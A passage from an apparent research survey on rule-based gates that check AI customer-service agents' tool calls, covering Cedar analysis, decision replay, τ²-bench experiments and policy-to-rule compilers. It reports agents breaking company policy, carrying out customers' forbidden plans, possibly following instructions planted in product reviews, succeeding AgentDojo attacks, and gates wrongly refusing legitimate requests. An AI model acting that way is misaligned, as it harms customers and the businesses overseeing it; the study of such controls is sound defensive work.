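Access rules often refer to groups, ownership and other relationships that are hard to express in a grid. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing such rules separately from application code. A Cedar request includes a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context, such as the time. For a refund, these could be the agent, "issue refund", the order and the amount. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

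*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that translates policies into a formula for an SMT solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. To compare an old and a new set of policies, the compiler produces a formula that is true when one set allows a request and the other denies it. Any solution is a concrete request on which the two sets differ. If no solution exists, the sets give the same answer to every possible request. On three example applications, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

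AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source policy analysis toolkit in June 2025, works through an example from a photo-sharing application. One policy lets users view photos they own, as well as any PNG or JPEG that isn't private. A developer splits it into three shorter policies: a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files. The new version is easier to read and looks equivalent, but the toolkit reports that it is less permissive. Because a forbid overrides every permit, owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the image permit restores the original behaviour, and the solver proves the two versions equivalent. Test requests would have caught the mistake only if one had an owner asking to view their own private photo.

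The toolkit can also report that a new policy set is more permissive than the old one, or that each set allows something the other denies. Within a single set, it finds permits that have no effect because another policy already covers or cancels them, conditions that can never be true, and actions that the policies always deny.

A team can check policies against a requirement in the same way. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar policies. The shop could write "the agent may refund at most $500" as an outer limit and use the solver to check whether its working policies ever allow more. If they do, the solver returns an example, such as a $600 refund to a gold customer under a permit written for a holiday promotion.

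All these answers depend on the schema, a file that lists the application's actions, its types of data and their attributes. Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this by taking a code-hosting site's policy that covers a list of actions and replacing it with a separate policy for each action. The solver proves the two versions equivalent. They then add a new action to the schema as a member of the "write to repository" group. The original policy covers every member of the group and the replacements don't, so the two versions are no longer equivalent. A team that adds a tool to an agent can likewise change the agent's permissions without editing any policy. If the new tool joins a group called "refund tools", every permit for the group applies to it immediately.

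Missing data can also stop a rule from working. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores a policy that causes an error while it runs. Ignoring a permit can only make the decision stricter, but ignoring a forbid removes the prohibition. LeanGuard refuses the call if either kind of policy causes an error. Cedar offers a validator that uses the schema to reject most policies that could fail, such as one that reads an optional order date without first checking that the order has one. A rule such as "forbid the refund if there is a date and it is more than 30 days ago" passes validation but doesn't stop a refund on an order without a date.

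The solver also cannot check how the application calculates the facts it supplies. Cedar policies have no side effects, so they cannot keep a running total of refunds, and the application has to supply the total with each request. The analysis can prove that the policies deny a refund whenever the supplied total is too high, but not that the application adds up the refunds correctly.

Cedar can be analysed this way because its designers left out features such as general loops. Rego, a popular alternative, is more expressive and builds on Datalog, a database language for which no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent. An organisation that wants proofs about its rules must therefore accept limits on how it writes them.

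### Simulating a change

Impact simulation runs changed rules over past or invented cases to estimate how many customers the change will affect. A solver can prove that a new policy is stricter, but it cannot make this estimate. Business rule systems offered impact simulation long before anyone used rules as guardrails for AI agents.

IBM's *Workflow to create and run simulations* describes how to simulate rule changes in Operational Decision Manager (ODM), the company's BRMS. The user first defines metrics, or values to take from each case, such as "the amount of the loan when the loan is approved". The user then defines performance indicators that combine a metric across cases, for example into a sum or an average for each customer category. The user supplies the cases in a spreadsheet, with one complete case per row, or connects a database for larger sets. ODM runs the rules on every case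 and produces a report. After changing the rules, the user runs the simulation again and compares the two reports side by side.

In ODM, a test file contains the expected result for every case, and the software checks whether the rules produce it. A simulation does not use expected results and reports only the consequences of the rules, which the user has to judge.

Suppose the shop wants to lower its limit for automatic refunds from $100 to $80. It runs the new table over last month's 2,000 requests and finds that 140 would move from "allow" to "ask a human". Reviewing them at five minutes each would take an employee almost 12 hours. The manager can weigh this time against the money the lower limit might save, and can read some of the 140 requests before deciding, which is worthwhile because totals can hide changes. If a new rule denies ten refunds that the old one allowed and allows ten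 similar ones that the old one denied, the total paid out may hardly change even though twenty customers get a different answer.

Suitable data for simulations can be hard to find, according to *Connecting IBM Business Automation Insight historical events with IBM Operational Decision Manager*, an article by the consultancy Decide Soluciones. It recommends reusing logged decisions, which already contain the inputs in the right format. Past cases also have to resemble future ones, an assumption that FICO's *Now introducing Decision Simulation* acknowledges even while promoting the company's own simulation tool. For example, if a shop sold only in dollars last month, its refund records can't show how a rule would handle requests in pounds.

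### Replaying a past decision

To replay a decision, an auditor gives the recorded inputs to the same rules and compares the result with the recorded verdict. Suppose the agent proposed a $250 refund on a 20-day-old order, and the auditor examines the decision two weeks later:

| What the log must hold | Example | Consequence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule version | refund table, version 7 | The auditor may apply new limits to an old request |
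| Arguments | the order number, $250 | There is no request to evaluate |
| Facts | order age: 20 days | The database now gives 34 days, and the replay returns "deny" |
| Verdict | ask a human (row 2) | There is no recorded result to compare with the replay |

The log must therefore store the values of the facts at the time of the decision, not just their sources. For a spending cap, the facts include the running total before the call. If a predicate used a language model as a judge, the log should store its output, because a second run may produce a different one. The rule version has to identify everything that can affect the result, including the hit policy, the default outcome and the bindings.

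ODM can record most of this. IBM's *Execution trace API* lists the exact version of the ruleset, the rules that ran and their order, the data objects each rule used, and the engine's working memory. However, much of this recording is optional. In IBM's *Task 6*, a tutorial on monitoring, an auditor looks up why an application rejected a loan, but finds the record only because a developer had switched on monitoring for that ruleset. The tutorial stores its records in Decision Warehouse, which has been deprecated since version 9.0.0. For IBM's newer decision runtime, *Execution trace for decision runtime* states that the trace is null unless the calling application requests one.

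A log can also record too little to be useful. On IBM's user forum, Ibis (2025), in *Decision Trace with Java XOM ruleapp*, described turning on tracing and getting records that named some objects but contained none of the data the application had sent or received. Another user blamed a mismatch between the program's data classes and the rules' vocabulary. Nobody could replay a decision from such records, even if they list every rule that ran. One forum post doesn't show how common the problem is, but an organisation can easily check for it by replaying a few decisions soon after installing a system.

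Sankar and colleagues carried out this check on all the customer-service runs in which LeanGuard had controlled the agent. Before each decision, LeanGuard records a snapshot of the data the decision depends on in its journal, so that later tool results cannot replace it. Replaying the journals reproduced all 7,720 decisions, and Lean confirmed each of the 1,613 policy denials among them as a theorem.

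This is good evidence that the journals were complete and that the program always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but it does not show that the answers were right. If a courier marks a lost parcel as delivered, the replay repeats the mistake. The auditor can still see that the verdict depended on the delivery status and ask the courier about it.

Replay also works on agents that ran without a gate, as long as a journal exists. Sankar and colleagues applied the same policy to their unguarded runs and found at least 33 calls it would have denied, all of which had changed data. An organisation could audit an agent this way before using the rules to block anything.

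In principle, a team that has a model's weights, the complete prompt and the random settings can also rerun the model. But many organisations use models through a provider's service and cannot keep an old version available. Even a perfect rerun would only repeat the tool call, with nothing like "row 2" to explain it.

### The agent's response and its reasons

A simulation on past cases assumes that the same cases would have arrived under the new rules. That assumption is roughly true for refund forms, since most customers don't know the shop's internal limits. It is less safe for an agent, because each call in the agent's log is partly a response to earlier verdicts.

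With the lower limit of $80, the simulation sends the $90 refund in the log to an employee, which adds one case to the employee's workload. But a live agent that receives "ask a human" might instead split the refund in two, offer store credit or give up. The log is therefore reliable evidence only up to the first decision that the new rules would change, because the rest of the conversation might have gone differently. Ray's proof about gates and logs relies on the same difficulty.

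The wording of a refusal alone can change how an agent responds. Sankar and colleagues ran five models with two versions of LeanGuard that enforced the same rules. One version reported only that the call had not run. The other also stated the broken rule and gave a hint, such as a reminder to ask the customer for confirmation. With the longer message, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and one small model's average number of attempts at each denied action fell from about 1.9 to 1.4. Agents also corrected 48 of 526 denied actions, compared with 34 of 620 with the shorter message. Some of the difference may be chance, since each task ran only once per version. A simulation that applied the rules to recorded calls could not have predicted these changes, because the rules were identical. To learn how an agent will react to a new refusal, a team has to run the agent with the new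 rules, preferably in a test copy of the shop.

Similarly, an auditor can't learn from the log why the agent acted as it did. For the 45-day-old headset order, the log shows that the agent proposed a $250 refund and that row 4 denied it. The agent may have relied on the customer's "about two weeks", misread the date in the order record or followed an instruction planted in a product review, and the gate's entry would be the same in each case. Sankar and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the point where calls execute and exclude the model's reasoning.

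Saving the whole conversation gives the auditor more evidence and may reveal a planted instruction. If the model writes out its reasoning, that can also offer clues, although it may not match what determined the call. Auditing is hardest when the gate allows a mistake, such as a refund on the wrong customer's order, because the log entry looks just like one for a correct refund.

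## Controlled experiments on policy compliance by AI agents

Researchers study how a gate affects an agent's behavior by running the agent on the same tasks with and without it. Most of these experiments use τ²-bench, a public benchmark from 2025 in which agents handle customer service for a simulated airline, online shop or telephone company. In the main tests, gates stopped most or all of the violations that their rules covered. Some gates also helped agents complete more tasks, mainly in the airline simulation, while others made little difference or led agents to complete a few less.

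### How τ²-bench works

In each τ²-bench task, a language model plays the customer from a script. The script might tell it to ask for a refund to a different account and to complain if the agent refuses. The agent has the company's written policy in its prompt, along with tools that read or change a database. The benchmark scores the run mainly by checking whether the database ended up in the right state. It has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

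The airline's tools carry out many forbidden calls without returning an error. Its cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, while the shop's cancellation tool also checks that the order is pending and the reason is valid. Reddy and colleagues therefore used the shop as a control, since a gate there mostly repeats checks that the tools already make.

Customers and agents both behave differently from run to run, so researchers repeat each task. They report the average success rate, pass^1, and sometimes pass^k, an estimate of how often k runs of the same task would all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

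pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A task that succeeds in 3 of 5 runs scores 3/5 = 60% for pass^1, but only 3/10 = 30% for pass^2 and zero for pass^4.

### Designs of the tested gates

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer that the agent is about to make, and the check tests whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If so, the enforcement action pauses the agent and asks the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action instead, or have the model re-examine its plan. The last option depends on a model's judgement, so its result is less predictable than a plain refusal.

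AgentSpec's own tests covered program code, household robots and self-driving cars. AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay. These results provide little evidence about customer service, where a rule often depends on what happened earlier in the conversation.

The NOMOS gate of Yu and colleagues applies such rules using facts it collects from tool results and the customer's messages. It enforced ten rules for the airline and five for the shop, all of which a compiler had produced from the written policies. The gate lets each confirmation cover only one attempt, which caused a problem in one run. The customer approved a booking, but the first call failed because of a formatting error. The agent immediately retried, and the gate blocked the second call because the approval had already been used. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm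 again, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. Its rules can specify the order of calls. For example, before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and the result must match the order's owner. Agent-C combines the rules, the history and the proposed call into a formula for an SMT solver, the kind of program Cedar's analysis uses. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C backs up and has the model generate a different call. This requires access to the probabilities of the model's next words, which commercial providers don't fully expose, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and prompts the model again.

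*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system built around a graph of events. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with links to the later events that may depend on it. Rules written in Datalog can follow these links through any number of steps. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. An airline rule blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for any. FORGE can miss a violation if the graph lacks a link, or block a permitted action if it contains an unnecessary one.

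### Violations with and without a gate

Yu and colleagues ran the same 26-billion-parameter model with and without their gate. They measured violations with a separate checker, which applied 16 hand-written rules to the airline transcripts and 11 to the shop transcripts. If they had used the gate's own rules, the gate would have passed almost automatically.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
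|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| Executed state-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Calls that complied | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

A gate can lower the violation rate simply by preventing the agent from acting, so the number of compliant calls also matters. That number hardly changed at the airline and rose at the shop. Total airline calls fell by two thirds, but nearly all of this fall came from violations. Safe completion, the share of runs that pass the benchmark's scoring without any violation, also rose in both.

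These figures depend heavily on how the confirmation clause is interpreted. The table uses the strict reading, under which a customer's "yes" to a list of two changes covers only one of them, while the more lenient batch reading lets it cover both.

Under the batch reading, the violation rate without a gate falls to 36.8% at the airline and 13.6% at the shop. With the gate, the rates are 2.6% and 5.3%, so the gate reduces violations 14-fold instead of 26-fold at the airline, and 2.6-fold instead of 4.5-fold at the shop.

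Under the batch reading, about 223 of the 353 airline calls made without the gate comply. That is roughly twice as many calls as the agent made with the gate, so the drop in calls must include some that complied. Safe completion still rises with the gate at the airline, from 35.6% to 47.6%, but barely changes at the shop, from 47.1% to 47.8%. Yu and colleagues argue that the policy's wording supports the strict reading. A company that cares about its customers' patience might well choose the batch reading, which would require a different confirmation rule.

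The checker was imperfect too. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of 160 calls against the same clauses, without access to the checker's verdicts. The model's verdicts matched the checker's on about half of the calls. Of the 77 disagreements, 43 concerned the interpretation of the policy, mostly the confirmation clause. Three revealed violations at the shop that the checker had missed. After the researchers added two rules to the checker, the shop's measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to the 6.9% in the table, because the gate had no rule for those clauses either.

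The gate and the checker also shared an error. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers move to a different cabin on the same flights, and both sets of rules forbade these cabin changes. The error affects the measured rate only slightly, since 10 of the 234 violations without the gate were cabin changes with nothing else wrong. But it made the gate refuse legitimate upgrades, and comparing the gate with the checker could not reveal it.

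Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. LeanGuard let no forbidden call through, while the 1,390 unguarded runs contained at least 33. That seems few compared with the 234 that Yu and colleagues found in 250 runs. The main reason is probably that Sankar and colleagues could not check whether the customer had consented when they examined the unguarded runs afterwards. In the guarded runs, where they could check this, LeanGuard stopped 338 attempted changes that the customer had not confirmed.

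Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, to measure the share of runs that followed the policy throughout. Without Agent-C, the share in retail tasks was 38% for Qwen3-32B and 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In airline tasks, it was 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and 71% for GPT-5. With Agent-C, the share was 100% in every case.

The researchers also wrote 17 shop scripts in which the customer seeks something the policy forbids. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the customer's harmful plan in 5 of the 17 without Agent-C and in none with it. In a similar case from the benchmark itself, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although the policy in its prompt prohibited this.

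Agent-C's perfect score, like LeanGuard's, follows from its design and doesn't show that the rules match the policy. The shop allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but Agent-C's rule, as printed, accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". Something else has to check that the card is already on the customer's account.

### Four hand-written gates

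Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline. One blocks cancellations that the policy forbids because of the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken. The other three block incorrect baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read.

With these gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition. A replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs found almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising pass^5 from 8.0% to 26.0% in the original test.

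The gains were largest where the gates intervened. On the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, success rose by 19.2 percentage points. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Weighting both by their share of the tasks gives the total:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

The researchers then audited each gate, together with a fifth that they had tried but left out of the main set. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the rejected call:

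| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing a record | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy (left out) | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 calls that the agent needed to make. At a real airline, it would have consistently kept customers from getting the bags they were entitled to. The test may also overstate the other gates' accuracy, because it counts a rejection as correct whenever the reference solution didn't need the call, even if the policy allowed the call.

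Only the cancellation gate clearly helped task success. Removing it from the set of five gates lowered success, while removing any one of the other four raised it. In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to make a cancellation look permissible. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The cancellation gate checked the booking time in the database, so the customer's false claim did not affect the outcome.

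The same four gates raised the success rate of gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, from 61.2% to 71.6%. The margin of error puts the gain between 0.4 and 20.8 points, and the researchers did not repeat the test. The model still attempted forbidden changes, since the gates rejected calls in 43 of its 250 runs.

On eight tasks from the shop, a separate set of gates lowered success from 40 of 64 runs to 37, partly because a programming error blocked corrected calls. As another control, Reddy and colleagues used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose tools generally report bad calls as errors. Their gate rejected nothing there, but success fell from 52.5% to 51.0%, so differences of a point or two can arise in such experiments without any intervention.

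### Why gates help more at the airline

The other studies show a similar difference between the airline and the shop:

| Study | Agent | Domain | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | Airline | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B | Airline | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| | | Shop | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Average of three frontier models | Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
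| | | Shop | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Sankar and colleagues, with feedback | Average of five Qwen models | Airline | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| | | Shop | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| | | Telephone company | 73.3% | 75.8% |

Yu and colleagues' gain on the airline tasks is within the margin of error for pass^1, but not for pass^2 to pass^4. Their small loss on the shop tasks could also be due to chance.

In the airline tasks, a forbidden cancellation usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the run fails even if the agent does everything else correctly. A gate that blocks the cancellation gives the agent another chance. Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE blocked calls in only 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. The success rate in those 33 combinations rose by 31.1 points, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain. GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1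 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

The shop's tools already reject many forbidden changes, and a gate mainly adds the confirmation rule, which accounted for 84% of the NOMOS gate's refusals there. An agent that exchanges a lamp without asking for confirmation breaks the policy, but if the customer wanted the exchange, the database is correct and the run passes. Blocking such a call can't improve the score, and it adds a step at which the agent can fail. Without the gate, 52 of the 239 successful shop runs contained a violation under the strict reading.

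Many airline tasks also give an agent full credit for refusing an improper request and changing nothing. When Yu and colleagues repeated their airline test with Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% with the gate. The agent made only 28 database changes in the 250 runs with the gate, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change. The same caution would be much less useful in a company where most requests are legitimate.

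LeanGuard's results show how a gate can reduce success. Without LeanGuard, overall success was 72.7%. It fell to 70.9% when refusals explained the broken rule, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 68.9% when refusals gave no explanation, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The losses came from the shop, where LeanGuard allowed only one modification per order, a stricter rule than the benchmark's. That rule stopped 158 calls and may explain part of the loss.

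Explaining refusals to the agent may also have contributed to the gains in the other studies. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have recovered partly because each rejection included an explanation of what was wrong. Only LeanGuard's developers tested the effect of explanations separately, and the two-point advantage they found over unexplained refusals could have been due to chance.

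Agent-C raised Qwen3-32B's utility score at the shop from 25.5% to 53.3%. Kamath and colleagues count a run toward utility only if the agent both finishes the task and follows the policy, so the measure resembles safe completion. An unguarded agent gets no credit for a run that finishes the task but violates the policy, so the higher score is consistent with the pattern.

The gains were smaller for stronger models, which broke the policy less often. Averaged over the tests, Sonnet 4.5's utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 70.6%. The abstract for the ICLR machine-learning conference, also titled *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gives lower figures, with Sonnet 4.5 rising from 66.1% to 69.3% and GPT-5 from 61.0% to 64.3%, but the gains in both versions are between three and five points.

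### Gates and model verifiers

On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues also compared task success under the NOMOS gate and under their rebuilt version of PolicyGuard, the model verifier:

| | No protection | Gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Average time per run | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Extra model calls in 250 runs | – | 0 | 347 |

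The verifier succeeded about as often as the gate, with differences within the margin of error, but took much longer. Its success depended on the model behind it. When the researchers switched to a model they could run locally, its pass^5 fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's. PolicyGuard's developers might have got better results from their original system.

Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a verifier with eight billion parameters, alongside Agent-C. In the shop setting, DynaGuard increased the share of Qwen3-32B's runs that followed the policy from 38% to 77%, but utility fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. AgentSpec, with rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for the comparison, reached 84% compliance and 37.4% utility. It may have fallen short of full compliance partly because of how they translated the policy, since AgentSpec lets rule writers define their own predicates.

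A larger model also makes mistakes that a few lines of code would avoid. In the audit of the NOMOS checker, 30 of the 77 disagreements arose because Sonnet 4.5 got facts in the transcript wrong. In four cases, it judged that a booking made 23 hours earlier was outside the 24-hour cancellation period. In seven others, it rejected a cabin change because the passenger might already have flown, although every flight on the reservation was in the future. Sonnet 4.5 made these errors while auditing finished conversations, but a verifier that made them during a conversation would turn away customers with valid requests.

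When given the full policy, the same judge also flagged 14 calls under clauses for which the checker had no rule, including a failure to recalculate a price. A company could use a gate to check dates, amounts and statuses, and a model for clauses that need interpretation, but these studies did not test that combination.

Speed also varies among rule-based systems. The NOMOS gate takes about three microseconds per decision. FORGE's median decision time is under a millisecond. It added less than 7% to the median running time of a task and less than 4% to the average cost of model calls. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 333 seconds without it and 494 seconds with DynaGuard. Running a solver and regenerating rejected calls can therefore take almost as long as running a second model.

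### Simulated customers, older models and the researchers' own rules

A simulated customer will confirm a third change as readily as the first, whereas a real person may stop answering or telephone the company instead. In the experiments, an extra confirmation only adds a few lines of conversation, so the results probably underestimate the burden of the strict reading. In LeanGuard's tests, a separate model call replaced the screen on which a customer would approve a change, and it sometimes produced incorrect approvals. Real customers also make requests that the benchmark scripts don't include.

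Most of the detailed evidence on violations comes from small models, and newer versions have since replaced the stronger models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Better models may commit fewer violations for a gate to correct. The shop results suggest this, with 93% compliance for Sonnet 4.5 and 38% for Qwen3-32B. But Sonnet 4.5 reached only 70% in the airline setting, so a strong model can still often break a detailed policy.

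The researchers also chose or reviewed the rules themselves. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks they had used to select the set of gates. Their replication changed the random seeds but kept the tasks. On just eight tasks with many of the targeted violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4, which shows how much the choice of tasks matters. A fairer test would freeze the rules and then give the agent new tasks.

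The five studies of customer service all used benchmarks from the same family, so they are not independent tests of the airline result. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, clear rules and tasks that lead agents to break those rules, but found none. The closest was WorkBench, which simulates office work. When they tried their five gates on it, only one ever rejected a call, because the benchmark's cooperative tasks seldom led the agent to break a rule. If a company's daily work resembles WorkBench more than the simulated airline, a gate will have fewer violations to prevent and less opportunity to improve task success.

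## Experiments on turning written policies into executable rules

In the benchmark tests, researchers wrote or reviewed the rules that their gates enforced. A company usually starts from a policy manual, and somebody has to translate its sentences into predicates and bindings. This translation can change what the policy means, because a gate applies only what the rule states. An employee who reads "authenticate the customer before doing anything" understands that authentication includes looking up the customer's account, but a gate that enforced the sentence literally would block the lookup. Such errors are hard to notice afterwards because the manual still reads correctly and the rule may look like an accurate copy of it.

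A rule translated from a policy clause can be unable to run, for example because it waits for an event that can never happen. Software can often check for this. A rule can also run but differ from its clause, and checking for that requires evidence about what the clause means. Finally, a rule can match its clause exactly when the clause itself was a mistake, and only the organisation can decide whether the clause was right.

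### Collecting rules from documents and experts

In a BRMS project, analysts traditionally turn written policies into rules by hand. They read manuals, contracts and regulations, mark the sentences that state a condition or a limit, and interview the staff who apply them. They then restate each requirement in the system's vocabulary and go through example cases with an expert. Public agencies do the same task when they turn legislation into software, and some have mistranslated the law.

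Even a short sentence can have two readings. *AutoCedar* gives the example of a musician who shares an album through an app. Band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track". This could allow the producer to download tracks whether or not they belong to the band, or only if they do. The word "also" favours the first reading, but an executable rule can implement only one of them.

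In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) automated much of the analysts' work for a simulated airline with 14 tools. A language model links passages of the policy to tools, splits the passages into separate requirements, and writes example requests that comply with or violate each requirement. An expert can then correct the result on a screen that shows which sentences of the policy have no rule covering them.

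Zwerdling and colleagues compared GPT-4o's links with a set they had made by hand. The model's links had a precision of 0.88, meaning that 88% of them were correct. Its recall was 0.77, so it missed almost a quarter of the links it should have found. The researchers consider recall more important, since an expert can delete a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one. When they added irrelevant policies to the document, a combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. Company manuals are often longer and messier than the benchmark's policy, so the links may be less accurate there too.

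### The four passes of the NOMOS compiler

The compiler that Yu and colleagues built for their NOMOS gate uses a language model in only one of its four steps, or passes:

1. **Parse.** An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one comes from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only write "block when" followed by a condition from a fixed list, and it names the tools to guard.
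3. **Resolve.** A program checks every proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. **Materialise.** A program writes out the remaining rules with their source sentences and a report of every repair and rejection.

When the model could write rules freely, some came out reversed and blocked the case that the policy permitted. The model now selects a condition from the fixed list, and the program determines whether the result is a prohibition or a precondition. Because the model's answers vary, the compiler runs the extraction five times and keeps a rule only if a majority of the runs produce the same type, predicate and tool.

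Besides the fixed list and the code behind it, people have to prepare a table of the tools that can satisfy a condition and a table of the arguments that each predicate reads. The checks then only compare sets of names, which takes milliseconds. The checks cannot show that a condition on the list means the same as the policy clause.

### A rule that blocked authentication

The simulated shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding her user ID from her email address or from her name and postcode. The parser isolates this clause. The model then selects the condition "user has not been authenticated" and applies it to all of the shop's tools.

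This rule creates a deadlock. A customer gives her email address, and the agent proposes to look up her ID, but the gate blocks the lookup because she has not been authenticated. Only that lookup, or the one by name and postcode, could authenticate her. The rule blocks both, so no customer could get anything done.

The third pass finds the error with one subtraction:

tools to guard = tools the model named − tools that can satisfy the condition

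The second set contains the two lookup tools, so the program removes them from the rule. The final rule guards ten other tools, including those for cancelling orders and changing addresses, and still requires authentication first, as the clause does. The compiler's report lists the two removed tools, the clause, and the reason for the repair.

This check examines one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other. For example, one might require an order lookup before authentication while the other requires authentication before an order lookup. Yu and colleagues wrote a pair of rules with this kind of circular dependency, and their gate loaded it without a warning.

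### Structural defects and their frequency

The model proposed 79 rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. The program repaired or rejected 37% and 13% of them for structural defects, meaning that they referred to real tools but could not work properly:

| Defect | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers "all tools" and the program cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
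| No available tool can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks a tool that it depends on | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

None of the proposals named a tool that didn't exist. The percentages count proposals from five readings of the same policy, so one recurring mistake can be counted several times, and the percentages don't measure the share of clauses that the model mistranslated. Merging duplicates and dropping proposals without a majority left the ten airline rules and five shop rules that the gate enforced in the experiments.

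To see what the checks prevented, Yu and colleagues froze a separate batch of 69 airline and 46 shop proposals and processed it repeatedly with different checks switched off. Without any checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 shop rules, 3 of which could not function. One of the shop rules was the authentication deadlock. With every check on, it produced 8 airline rules and 4 shop rules, all of which could function. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the checks remove the same faults that define a rule as unable to function. The results without checks are more informative, because they show how poor the rules would have been if the compiler had relied only on the model and the majority vote.

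A larger commercial model made fewer kinds of structural mistake, but still made some. Six of its 91 proposals read an argument the tool did not have. The model also produced a rule requiring authentication for all 14 airline tools, although the simulated airline has no authentication tool. That rule would have blocked every call, but the gate removed it because it repeats some of the checks when it loads a rule file.

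The researchers chose their checks after seeing what went wrong, and another defect appeared with new tools. In AgentDojo's office tasks, a predicate used an argument named "recipient", but the email tool's argument was named "recipients". Because the predicate was part of a prohibition, the missing argument meant that the prohibition never applied and every email was allowed. In the benchmark's workplace chat tasks, the agent carried out 15 of 105 attacks through tools whose rules were inactive in this way.

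Yu and colleagues added a check that replaces the predicate with a broader one, which can read a tool's target whatever name the tool uses for it. After this repair, no attack in the chat tests succeeded, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 57.1% before the repair and 90.5% without a gate. The broader predicate refuses any channel, person or link that the user did not name, and much of the agent's ordinary work involved links and channels it had found in messages.

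### Replaying rules over successful conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still block an action that its policy allows. The simulated telephone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests *while* a bill was overdue. The condition was valid, the tool existed and its arguments matched, but the rule blocked requests in the only situation in which the company sends them.

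Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations of an agent without a gate, much as a BRMS simulates a change on past cases. They used only conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful, and the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. The same predicate guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of the 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed this useful restriction, so the screen reports each combination of rule and tool separately.

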